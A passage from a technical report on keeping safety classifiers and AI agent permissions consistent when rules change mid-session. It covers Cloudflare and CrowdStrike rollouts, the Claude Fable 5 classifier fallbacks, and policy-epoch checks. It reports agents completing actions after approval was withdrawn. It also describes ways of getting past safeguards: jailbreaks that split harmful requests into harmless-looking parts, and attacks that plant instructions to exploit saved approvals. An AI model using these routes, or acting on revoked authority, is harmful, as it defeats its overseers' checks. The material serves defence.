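CrowdStrike repaired the mismatch within weeks. Its build tools now compare the two field counts, the sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it, and automated tests use a specific value in each field. The company also began testing every new rule before release and distributing rules in stages, starting with a small group of machines.

According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), a new distribution system was releasing all rules in this way by July 2025. Sensors could also detect that a machine was crashing repeatedly and switch it to a safe mode. Customers could set different schedules for test machines and critical ones, or pin their machines to a particular version of the rules. Pinning protects machines from faulty updates but also leaves them without newer detections. The sensor still runs partly in the kernel because CrowdStrike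 considers that access critical for defending against attackers who operate there.

In December 2025, Cloudflare announced that it would release configuration changes as carefully as software. Under the old process, described in Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a configuration change reached 90% of servers within seconds, while new software had to pass a series of checks, starting with employees' own traffic. The company called the speed of configuration changes useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

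Cloudflare declared the work complete in spring 2026. According to its completion report, also titled *Code Orange*, a system called Snapstone now releases most internal configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. AI reviewers also enforce written rules for new code, one of which bans the Rust shortcut that caused the November crash.

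Cloudflare (2026) acknowledged that the work itself caused an outage in February 2026. The company was automating a risky manual process for removing customers' internet addresses from its network, and the automated version broke.

Cloudflare also made its components keep using the last working configuration when they cannot read a new one, which it calls failing stale. If there is no usable old version, the component fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced protection is better than no service. For the bot module, Cloudflare chose to fail open.

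Failing stale would have worked well in November, when the last good file was often only minutes old. It is riskier when the new version fixes a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting. A server that rejects the new version stays vulnerable while appearing to work normally, so the operator needs an alarm that reports which version each server is running.

### Staged rollout against speed

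Staging limits the damage from a faulty update but delays the protection from a good one. Suppose an operator sends an update to 1% of servers, then to 10%, then to 50% and finally to all of them, with ten minutes between stages. On average, a server receives the update

$$10 \times (0.99 + 0.90 + 0.50) \approx 24 \text{ minutes}$$

later than it would have with an instant release.

Let $p$ be the chance that an update is faulty, $H$ the harm if a faulty update reaches every server, and $f$ the share of servers in the first stage. Let $a$ be the harm per hour from leaving every server without the update, and $\Delta$ the average delay in hours. If the first stage always reveals the fault, staging is worthwhile when

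$$p\,(1-f)\,H > a\,\Delta .$$

If one update in 10,000 is faulty, the 24-minute delay prevents more harm on average than it causes when $H/a$ is more than about 4,000 hours. At that threshold, a failure across the whole network does as much harm as going without the new rule for about five and a half months. Most rules against spam or minor abuse probably meet this condition. A rule that blocks an attack already in progress may not, and the operator can shorten the stages for it. If one update in 1,000 is faulty, the threshold falls to about 17 days.

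The three failures provide little support for instant release, because none of the faulty changes was an emergency measure. CrowdStrike's new rules were a routine release to collect data on possible new attack techniques. Cloudflare's feature file was one of nearly 300 it produced every day. In December, Cloudflare gradually released the change that protected customers from the React vulnerability. The faulty change, which it released instantly, only turned off a tool that nobody was using.

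If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to 1% of machines first and stopped when they crashed, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. But crashes are easy to detect, and a staged rollout catches only the faults that the operator monitors for. During the November outage, Cloudflare's old proxy gave every visitor a score of zero without producing any errors, so an operator who monitored only error rates would have continued the rollout. Catching that fault would have required monitoring the scores. It is even harder to detect that a filter has started to miss attacks, because the missed attacks look like ordinary traffic.

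Gradual release also keeps the old and new versions running side by side for longer, which gives an attacker more time to find a server with the old rules. Cloudflare has begun dividing its systems by customer group and updating one group at a time, starting with customers on its free plan. This limits how often one customer's requests alternate between versions, but a session still open when its group is updated will begin under the old rules and end under the new ones.

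## Changes to Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers during conversations

Most of Cloudflare's rules apply to one web request at a time, but the classifiers around a conversational AI model check the whole conversation at every turn, so a new version also checks messages that the old version allowed. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, is a well-documented case. Anthropic changed its safeguards three times in the first two months, and a conversation or coding task could easily still be under way when a change took effect.

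### From launch to Fable 5.2

Fable 5 is the public version of a model that Anthropic also offered to selected cyberdefenders, with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's output to train a competing one). When a classifier fired, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 before it had finished refining the classifiers, so it set them to fire on most requests about biology and chemistry. In early data, more than 95% of sessions still never fell back to Opus 4.8.

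Another safeguard limited help with developing frontier language models, at first without notifying the user. AI researchers objected, and on June 10 an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8" starting that week. Even if a response from the first days carried no fallback notice, the hidden safeguard may have limited it.

The second change made the cybersecurity classifier stricter. Amazon researchers had reported a way around it, and on June 12 the US government put export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique unlocked only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, but the company trained a new classifier to block it. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, the new classifier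 blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

During the suspension, Fable 5 was quiescent for more than two weeks, meaning no request was in progress. Saved conversations remained, however, and a user could resume one in July under the new classifier.

The third change made the biology classifier less strict. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules on what to allow and what to block. It then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer many more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, while requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model.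 By then, Anthropic had also changed the fallback model to Opus 5.

The 85% is a net figure, so the new classifier could still flag a few requests that the old one allowed.

Anthropic announced the retraining on August 7, but its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* dates the update to August 6. The update reached Claude's apps and Anthropic's developer platform first, and Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry were to follow. Until those platforms received it, Fable 5 could answer a question on one platform while a fallback model answered the same question on another.

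Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 with the same biology safeguards. Its cybersecurity safeguards let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, and they produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.2, the current version, came out on November 9. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that in most Claude applications, requests flagged for cybersecurity now go to Opus 4.8 and those flagged for biology to Opus 5.

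### What happens when a classifier fires

Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, set out the procedure for developers on launch day, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives the current details. In an application that uses the built-in fallback, a flagged request goes through these stages:

1. **Block.** The classifier stops Fable 5 before or during its response. The system records a refusal and its category, such as "cyber" or "bio". A refusal counts as a successful response, so a developer who monitors only error rates will not notice it.
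2. **Retry.** The same request goes to a fallback model. The developer can name up to three models or accept the one Anthropic recommends for the category. If the fallback model is overloaded, the refusal stands, so the system fails closed.
3. **Continuation.** If the block comes partway through a streamed response, the user has already seen some text. The fallback model receives that text and continues from it, but does not receive Fable 5's reasoning or any unfinished tool call. If the application is not streaming, the system leaves out the partial text and the fallback model starts again.
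4. **Later turns.** For about an hour, the system remembers which model answered and sends the conversation's later requests straight to it. Anthropic does not guarantee this, so the system may try Fable 5 again at any time.

An agent may also give parts of a task to subagents, each with its own context. If one subagent's request is refused, only that subagent switches from Fable 5 to the fallback model. Developers have to set up the fallback separately for each subagent's requests, or a blocked subagent will get only a refusal. If Anthropic updates a classifier partway through the task, the new version may block one subagent but not another because their contexts differ.

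The fallback models have their own classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 has biology safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 and can pass higher-risk cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. A conversation that moves from Fable 5 to Opus 5 therefore comes under different rules, even if Anthropic has updated nothing.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced a different arrangement for ChatGPT, in which conversations showing signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Nick Turley, who led ChatGPT, said later that month that this routing worked message by message and that each switch was temporary. OpenAI's aim was to find a model better suited to the message, whereas Anthropic's is to keep a dangerous capability out of reach. With routing by message, a new rule can apply to the next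 message, but a Claude conversation can stay on the fallback model that the old classifier sent it to.

### Why a flagged conversation stays flagged

A language model does not retain earlier turns by itself, so the application sends the conversation so far with each new request. Fable 5's classifiers check everything the model receives, including files, search results and stored memory. If a message triggers a block at turn 3, the same text is sent again at turn 4 and can trigger another block, even if the user's new message is only "thank you".

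Bricken and colleagues therefore advise developers to retry on the fallback model and keep the conversation there. Claude's apps also stay on the fallback model after a switch. The user can select Fable 5 again, but Anthropic warns that the original request may cause another fallback if it is still in the conversation, and suggests editing that request.

Resetting the conversation also removes the trigger. Sample code in an earlier version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* reset the conversation after a refusal. Anthropic now recommends a fallback model rather than a reset alone.

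A classifier update can also let a flagged conversation continue, if the new version allows the text that the old one flagged. But the update can also cause a flag in a conversation that had been running without trouble.

### Two conversations that span an update

Two invented conversations show both effects. They assume that Anthropic applies a new classifier to every new request, whenever the conversation began.

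On August 5, a user of the Claude app asks Fable 5 what some liver test results mean. The old biology classifier flags the question, and an Opus model answers it. The next day Anthropic installs the new classifier, which would allow the question, but the user notices no difference because the app keeps the conversation on Opus. When the user selects Fable 5 again, the new classifier checks the whole conversation, including the first question, and lets Fable 5 respond.

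How soon a conversation benefits from a looser rule therefore depends on what keeps it on the fallback model.

| Type of fallback | When the conversation returns to Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Claude's apps | When the user selects Fable 5 |
| Built-in fallback for developers | After about an hour, or sooner |
| Fallback in Anthropic's software development kit | When the application stops reusing its record of which model answered |
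| A developer's own retry code | Whenever that code allows it |

The second conversation starts on June 11. A developer asks Fable 5 why a program crashes when it opens certain image files. The classifier allows the question, and Fable 5 fixes the bug. Anthropic suspends the model the next day. On July 2 the developer returns and asks for a short release note about the fix. The new cybersecurity classifier flags the debugging discussion from June, so Opus 4.8 writes the release note.

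If the flag is a false alarm, it does little harm, since Opus 4.8 can write a release note. But if the new classifier is right and the June discussion did contain something dangerous, the fallback limits only what the next response can add. The developer already has the earlier answer. Opus 4.8 also receives it as part of the conversation, so the weaker model can build on the stronger model's work.

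On these assumptions, a stricter rule applies to an open conversation from its next Fable 5 turn, while a looser one may not apply until the conversation returns to Fable 5. This delay errs on the side of safety, but some users will keep getting weaker answers that the new rule doesn't require.

### What Anthropic leaves open

Anthropic's published descriptions don't confirm the assumption behind both examples, but it is plausible because the company lists the August update by platform and mentions no exception for conversations already in progress. Anthropic also doesn't say which classifier checks the rest of a response if an update arrives while Fable 5 is writing it, or whether an update clears the record that keeps a conversation on the fallback model.

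Developers cannot easily tell whether the classifiers changed during a conversation. According to Anthropic, each response includes the name of the model that wrote it, and a refusal can include a category, but none of the documented fields gives the classifier's version, so developers cannot log which version allowed each turn.

Evaluators have the same difficulty. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), records when a fallback model served a request, even if the system sent the request directly to that model. But anyone who ran a long test across August 6 would have had to infer the classifier's version from the date and platform.

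Developers can pin the fallback model by naming it, but Anthropic documents no similar setting for the classifier. It has a good reason not to offer one: a customer who pinned the June version would keep the weakness that the July version fixed. Adding the classifier's version number to each response would be less risky and would make a mixed conversation much easier to audit, but it could also help an attacker find a platform that still had the old version.

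### Judging an exchange in context

Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of its earlier ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in detail an earlier system they built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The generation before that used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's response. Testers found two general weaknesses. They could split a harmful request into parts that looked harmless until the model put them together, or they could have the model word its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. The remedy was an exchange classifier, which continuously judges the response, together with the conversation before it, as the model writes.

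Cunningham and colleagues tested both designs by paying people to attack them. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, less than half the rate.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power, so the final system uses it sparingly. A probe that needs little computing power screens every exchange by applying a simple formula to the guarded model's internal activity. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, but its first stage, as Cunningham and colleagues quote it, only "determines whether or not the content is related to biology". Anthropic's first stage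 screens for attempts to get around the safeguards.

| System | Computing cost, relative to separate classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusal rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

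The final system uses about a fortieth as much computing as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic, while the classifier ran in the background without blocking anything.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak (a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight questions). This is a strong result, but a rate based on one event is very uncertain. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts, which includes the rate for the old separate classifiers. Testers in the paid programme also found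 no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system without the probe, but expert testers outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Whether the results apply to a mixed conversation

Each row of the table describes one fixed system guarding one model. Cunningham and colleagues did not test conversations that began under one version and continued under another.

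Judging the exchange in context should help with such conversations. The export filter stored its count internally, but an exchange classifier takes most of its information from the conversation, which the new version also receives. Suppose the old rules allowed the first half of a dangerous procedure and the new rules allow only the second half. A filter that checked each message separately could let both halves through, one before the update and one after. An exchange classifier would receive the first half along with the user's request for the second.

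This protection works only while the first half stays in the conversation. Users can edit their messages, and an application may shorten or summarise a long history to save space. The classifier can then check only what remains. Anthropic partly addresses this with a separate safeguard, keeping data from Fable 5 for 30 days, in part to detect attacks spread across many requests.

The new classifier's measured rates are less likely to hold in a conversation that spans both versions. Such a conversation may include text that the new classifier would have blocked, or answers from a fallback model, and the new version's training and test data may contain few examples of this. Length could also matter, because Cunningham and colleagues cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) when they compared probes with other classifiers on stored attacks, and a long agent session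 can contain far more.

The probe works on the internal activity of one particular model, so if the conversation moves to a fallback model, that model needs its own probe, with its own error rates. The probe also keeps a running average of its score while the model writes, so that one odd word does not trigger a block. A new version installed partway through a response would start without that average, and could use the old version's average only if both versions scored text on the same scale.

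Whether earlier test results still apply also depends on the size of the change. According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers from the US and British governments found weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers both before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some of them individually, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure the whole safeguard architecture. A narrow patch probably leaves most verdicts unchanged, so earlier tests remain informative, but a system that has been restructured, or retrained on rewritten rules as in August, needs new tests.

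Those tests could include stored conversations in which testers switch classifiers at a random turn and compare the verdicts with those from a single version. Attackers could also start from histories that the old version had allowed, and try to get the new version to allow something that neither version would have allowed in a fresh conversation.

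## Agent permissions granted under an earlier policy

An updated classifier can recheck a whole conversation because it receives the conversation again at every turn. By default, nothing rechecks a permission after it is granted. An agent approved to make a payment may wait hours before making it, and the policy behind the approval can change in the meantime. Google had to solve a version of this problem for its human users, for whom the gap between approval and action is usually seconds.

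### The "new enemy" problem

The Zanzibar system stores the access lists for Google Drive, Calendar, Photos, YouTube and other services. It keeps copies of more than two trillion entries in over 30 places around the world (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, *Zanzibar*, 2019). A change takes time to reach every copy, so a server may briefly answer from an old list.

Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new text. If Bob opens the document and the server checks a copy of the list from before his removal, he can read the new text. Google's engineers call this the "new enemy" problem. It also arises when Alice removes Bob from a folder and Charlie then moves documents into it. A server that has registered the move but not the removal will show Bob the documents.

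Checking the very latest list every time would prevent this, but each check would have to wait for distant data centres. Zanzibar uses a token called a zookie, which contains a timestamp:

1. When Charlie saves the new text, the document service asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit. Zanzibar always answers this question from the latest list.
2. If the answer is yes, Zanzibar returns a zookie with the current time, and the service stores it together with the text.
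3. When Bob opens the document, the service sends the zookie with its request.
4. Zanzibar may answer from any copy of the list that is at least as recent as the zookie.

The times are therefore in the order

$$T_{\text{removal}} < T_{\text{new text}} \le T_{\text{check}},$$

so the check takes Bob's removal into account. This relies on Google's database giving an earlier timestamp to any change that led to another, even if Alice asked Charlie by phone.

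The guarantee covers only new content. A check on text from before the removal may still use the old list, so Bob may briefly be able to reopen text he could already read. Allowing checks to use older lists lets Zanzibar answer most requests from a nearby copy, typically in about 3 milliseconds.

Services can also define general rules, for example that anyone who may edit a document may also view it. Pang and colleagues designed Zanzibar to use a single version of these rules for each request, even when many servers share the work.

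### Hours between approval and action

Zanzibar checks Bob's access when he opens the document. With an AI agent, approval often comes much earlier than the action. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti et al., 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve payouts below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. The agent approves a $4,800 claim, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which needs senior approval. If the agent pays based on the first approval, it breaks the rule, even though that approval was correct when the agent gave it.

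The security organisation OWASP calls a similar failure "workflow authorization drift". In its example, a purchasing agent obtains an authorisation token, the user's spending limit then falls, and the agent still uses that token to complete the purchase.

Telling the agent about the change helps, but how much depends on the model. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports tests in which the owner of a task withdrew approval, or changed a fact the approval was based on, while the agent was working. When the agent was notified, there was at most one unauthorised completion for the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models. For Gemma, a family of open-weight models from Google, notification reduced the number from 34 to 10. A control that has to work with any model therefore needs a check outside the model.

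### How policy epochs work

A policy epoch is a number that rises with each policy change, and the system attaches it to every permission it grants. The check works as follows:

1. The system keeps a current epoch, say 41.
2. When it approves an action, it issues a permission that contains the number 41 and the details of the action, such as the recipient and the amount.
3. The policy changes, and the current epoch becomes 42. The system doesn't have to track down the permissions it has already issued.
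4. Just before the action takes effect, an enforcement point compares the permission's number with the current one.
5. If they match, the action goes ahead. If not, the enforcement point rejects it or sends it back for a complete new approval under epoch 42.

If the permission covers action $x$ and carries epoch $e_p$, the enforcement point lets an action $x'$ through at time $t$ only if

$$x' = x \quad\text{and}\quad e_p = e(t).$$

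A permission with an old epoch stops working. A network packet with an old version stamp is still handled under the old rules until it is delivered, but an agent's payment might wait in a queue until the next morning, which is too long to go on applying the old rules.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) applies the method to a trading agent. The agent's order is approved in epoch 41 and joins a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, and the epoch rises to 42. A program that treated everything in the queue as approved would still submit the order, but the epoch check rejects it.

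Shajari's epoch is a version number that rises whenever the agent's authority changes for any reason, even if nobody edited the policy, as when a market disruption takes the agent outside the conditions in which its developers tested it. A second, optional version number covers changes that affect one approval but not the agent's general authority. In Shajari's prototype, a gateway rejected outdated orders before they reached a simulated broker.

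The prototype did not test what happens if the epoch changes after the comparison but before the order goes out. To close that gap, *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the check, the use of the permission and the action to form one indivisible step. A withdrawal then cannot fall between the check and the action. It blocks the action if it comes before the step and is too late if it comes after. A database can do this with a write that succeeds only if the version number is unchanged. It is harder when another company, such as a bank, carries out the action, because that company may have no access to the operator's epoch.

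Wu and colleagues also make each permission usable only once. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission succeeded.

### Every action has to pass the check

An agent's request may pass through several programs before it takes effect, and one of them may legitimately change it, for example by replacing a merchant's name with a bank account number. A faulty program could put in an attacker's account number instead. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) therefore requires signed evidence for each such change. The final permission covers the exact action, and the last program in the chain checks the epoch, the expiry time and whether the permission has been withdrawn immediately before the action takes effect.

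Zheng and Yang tested the design on 2,560 simulated attacks based on 32 kinds of fault, and none caused a harmful effect. The best partial combination of controls let 65.6% through. The full system also completed all 700 harmless tasks and sent all 200 ambiguous ones for review. Because they built the attacks from their own list of faults, the result shows that the system follows its specification, but not how often real attacks would succeed.

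The guarantee assumes every action goes through the check. Zheng and Yang state this as a formal condition, and note that a single route around the check removes the guarantee for every effect the route can produce. An agent can send the same data by email, web request, browser, shell command or a message to another agent, so checking only the email tool would leave the other routes unchecked.

Replacement can open such a route if a background worker that started before the operator installed the epoch check keeps submitting orders without it. The operator has to stop or update those workers before relying on the new epoch.

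### What the check costs

Rejecting every outdated permission is safe only if the agent can get a valid one. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured both whether outdated permissions were rejected and whether the agent could get valid ones, by changing the policy between the agent's first look at it and the action. They compared three arrangements, each with 240 evaluations, 120 of which had a current policy that authorised the action the task required.

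| Arrangement | Wrong actions carried out | Authorised actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses a cached copy of the policy | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Agent rereads the current policy | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Agent rereads the policy, and a gate checks the version | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

The 50% error rate with a cached policy probably reflects the test's design. The figures fit a test in which the policy reversed every time, so that the cached copy always gave the wrong answer. An ordinary policy change affects far fewer actions.

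Rereading the policy removed nearly all the errors. The gate then stopped the one that remained, but it also blocked 37 authorised actions. The gate accepted an action only if its proposal was correctly linked to the current policy version and to the records behind it, and 70 of the 240 proposals were not. Language models make clerical mistakes with such links. In one saved run, a model correctly reported that the policy allowed the action but mistyped the reference to the record.

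Ordinary software could fill in these references instead. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues had a program rather than a model assemble records from their parts, and the share of authorised actions completed rose from 35% to 100%. A similar change might let many of the 37 blocked actions go through, though citing a policy version is a different task from assembling a record.

Based on the figures in the table, the gate is worthwhile if a wrong action does more than 37 times as much harm as blocking a right one. That is plausible for a large bank transfer but unlikely for a calendar invitation. The ratio is very uncertain because it is calculated from only one wrong action. If the evaluations were independent, the true error rate without the gate could be from about 0.01% to 2.3%.

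A second experiment tested whether the agent could correct a blocked action. The gate rejected an outdated proposal and returned a description of what was wrong, and the agent had one chance to write a new one. None of the 120 authorised actions went through. When the agent wrote its proposal from the updated policy from the start, all 120 did. Discarding an outdated proposal and starting again from the current policy therefore seems better than asking the agent to repair it.

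Even a current permission can cover something it shouldn't, because the epoch does not record where an action's contents came from. In the same researchers' main experiment, several messages each contained part of a protected record, and another agent could combine them and propose sending the whole record. A filter that checked each message separately let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions, while one that checked them together let through none. Both allowed 459 of 480 authorised actions. The researchers built these cases to isolate the mechanism. When models wrote the messages themselves, the forbidden record was recovered in only 3 of 60 cases. A policy change could split a record in the same way if some parts were released before the change and the rest after, much like the flow from A to C.

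### Consent that outlasts its task

Many coding agents save a user's approvals so that they don't have to ask again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined eight of these agents in *When Consent Outlives Context* and found that some approvals carried over into later tasks and sessions. The agents differ in what a saved approval covers. Goose saves the name of the tool, Gemini CLI the main command, Codex the opening part of a command, and OpenCode the exact command.

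The researchers measured the share of later actions that these saved approvals would let run without a prompt, counting only actions that would have needed approval in a fresh installation. With Goose, the share was 100% after one harmless task. With Gemini CLI, it was 12% after one task and 84% after 64. With Codex and OpenCode, it was 12% and 11% after 64 tasks.

An attacker can exploit this by waiting for a user to approve something harmless, or by arranging a harmless task that needs the right approval, and then planting malicious instructions in a later task. The team simulated this using 508 test attacks and six models. With no saved approvals, no attack succeeded, because every harmful action triggered a request for approval. After 64 harmless tasks, with approvals saved by tool name, the success rate was 35.1% for the worst-affected model. It stayed at or near zero for Claude Sonnet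 5 and Llama 3.3, which rarely attempted the harmful action. Almost all the increase came from the permission system, which by then allowed at least 98% of the harmful attempts without requesting approval. The models did not become more likely to attempt harmful actions as approvals built up.

Narrower approvals helped a great deal. The table gives the range for the four models that the attack clearly affected.

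| What a saved approval covers | Attack success after 64 tasks |
|---|---|
| Any use of the same tool | 11.4% to 35.1% |
| The same tool within a limited scope | 1.6% to 11.6% |
| The same tool on exactly the same resource | 1.2% to 3.9% |
| The current task only | 0% |

Even an exact match left some risk, because the same command can have a different effect later. If an attacker replaces the program that a command runs, the user's earlier approval covers the attacker's program. In tests on Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose themselves, saved approvals raised the success rate of such attacks by 24.9 percentage points on average.

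An operator could prevent reuse across tasks by raising the epoch at the end of each task. As with limiting approvals to the current task, users would then have to approve the same routine actions repeatedly.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that each grant list the kinds of change it may survive, such as a new entry in the agent's memory. Any other change, such as a new tool or a move from testing software to deploying it, suspends the grant until the user renews it. The approach depends on the monitor detecting the change, and the monitor could miss a replaced program that keeps its old name.

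### Tightening at once and loosening after review

Several designs apply restrictions immediately but hold expansions until someone approves them. *Progent* (2025), a permission system for agents that use tools, automates this with a logic solver. Before an update is installed, the solver searches for any tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If it finds one, the update needs explicit approval; otherwise the update goes ahead.

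The formal condition for a non-expanding change is that, in every context $c$,

$$A_{\text{new}}(c) \subseteq A_{\text{old}}(c),$$

where $A(c)$ is the set of actions that a policy allows in that context. Context includes the time, the evidence and anything the filter has recorded about the session so far. Wu and colleagues point out that a higher version number or a longer list of rules does not establish this. An added rule may be an exception that permits something new.

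If a session spans a non-expanding change, the old policy allows every action in it, including those taken after the change. Any limit that the old policy guaranteed for whole sessions therefore still holds. The leak from A to C could not follow such a change, because it needed a permission from B to C that the first version did not give.

The argument works only if both versions use the same record of the session. The export filter that restarted its counter expanded the agent's permissions, even though its cap stayed at 100. After 90 exports, the old version would have allowed 10 more, while the new one allowed 100.

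Some changes are restrictive in one respect and permissive in another. Suppose the old policy lets an agent pay anyone up to $100, and the new one lets it pay approved suppliers up to $500. Neither set contains the other. Zhang and Zhang require the same kind of evidence for such a change as for an expansion. To avoid delaying the restrictive part, the operator can first install a policy that allows only what both versions allow,

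$$A_{\text{interim}}(c) = A_{\text{old}}(c) \cap A_{\text{new}}(c),$$

which here means payments of up to $100 to approved suppliers. The limit can rise to $500 after the review.

Who carries out the review matters too. An agent's passed tests and clean record often come from the same session that would gain the extra authority, so a manipulated agent could help produce them. Zhang and Zhang let such evidence expand an agent's authority only up to a limit the user set at the start. In *Trident* (2026), a language model drafts the amendment, a separate checker compares it with a basic policy that no amendment can override, and the user confirms the result.

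A policy change that allows nothing new can still invalidate old permissions. If a new policy lowers the payment limit from $100 to $50, an existing permission to pay $80 has to lapse. Wu and colleagues therefore require a new decision whenever the current policy version differs from the one under which the permission was granted. This rule is simple, but it means that a new restriction on email would also invalidate the permission for every pending payment.

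Bhadane and colleagues avoid this by recording each fact and rule that an approval depended on. The approval lapses only if one of those changes. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, their system found 15 approvals that had gone out of date. It stopped 14 of the approved actions in time and reversed the effect of the remaining one. The comparison system never rechecked an approval, so the replay doesn't show an advantage over a simpler check at the moment of payment. The method also needs a complete list of what each decision relied on, which is hard to draw up if a language model made the decision.

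### When a sudden refusal does harm

Refusing an action can cause harm, so applying every restriction at once is not always safe. For example, the stricter braking filter took over when the car was already too close to the wall.

*Permission to Retry* (2026) describes a case in which an agent sends a refund and the payment service completes it, but the confirmation gets lost. Before a replacement worker takes over, the person who requested the refund loses permission to make changes. If the worker sends the refund again, the customer may receive it twice. If it assumes the refund failed, the company's records will be wrong. If it stops, nobody finds out what happened.

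The worker needs permission to look up the first refund. This is separate from permission to send another, so a policy that forbids new refunds can still allow the lookup. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that withdrawing an agent's credentials does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted. Only the payment service can cancel that request.

Payment systems usually catch duplicates by giving each request an identifier and ignoring a second request with the same one. This works less well with agents because, after a timeout, an agent may change its plan and split a $100 refund into two of $50, each with a new identifier.

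A policy change can leave a database migration half finished even if every message arrives. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer accounts to a new database, deleting each old copy as it goes. After 6,000 accounts, the operator installs a rule that agents may not write to customer databases. The change is non-expanding, so it takes effect at once. The agent can no longer move the other 4,000 accounts forward or the first 6,000 back, because both need write access. The company's website will be missing thousands of accounts whichever database it reads from.

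Before restricting a task in progress, the operator should therefore check that the new policy leaves a way to reach an acceptable stopping point. If $s$ is the current state and $\mathcal{S}_0$ the set of acceptable stopping points, there must be actions $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each allowed by the new policy when its turn comes, such that

$$s \xrightarrow{x_1} s_1 \xrightarrow{x_2} \cdots \xrightarrow{x_n} s_n \in \mathcal{S}_0.$$

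For an agent, this corresponds to being inside the recoverable set. In the migration, such a sequence exists only if the new rule temporarily allows the agent to finish the job or undo it.

One way to provide the exception is to decide at the start how to undo each step. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes labelling every change a task makes. The system could then reverse those changes by restoring a saved copy or, where there is none, by taking a compensating action such as a refund. It must not undo other agents' work. In the migration, restoring the old database from a copy made that morning would also erase any orders customers had placed since.

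*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that the permission should include the compensating action. An outside company's agent may have no access to the original plan, so the permission may be the only place it can find instructions for undoing its part. The paper calls this proposal "highly contestable", and one objection is that whoever plans the task should handle undoing work, not the permission system.

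Some steps, such as sending an email, cannot really be undone. A planner can put them last, so that a policy change is more likely to arrive while the task can still be reversed.

If the operator is tightening the policy because an attacker controls the agent, the attacker could use an exception for unfinished work to damage the accounts with the remaining write access. In that case the operator should revoke the agent's access immediately and give the cleanup to a separate program that can only move accounts between the two databases. Somebody has to write and test that program before the migration begins.

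## False-alarm guarantees when a statistical monitor is replaced

A single comparison can show whether a permission is out of date, but some monitors collect weak evidence over many steps and raise an alarm only when enough has built up. Their designers can often guarantee that the chance of a false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%. Replacing such a monitor mid-session can erase the evidence, as it erased the export filter's count, and can also invalidate the guarantee.

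The guarantee is hard to keep even if nobody replaces anything, because an ordinary test with a 5% error rate has that rate only if the data are checked once. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, repeated such a test after every new observation on streams in which nothing had changed. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another. An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate however often someone checks the result and whenever they decide to stop.

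### Betting against a safety certificate

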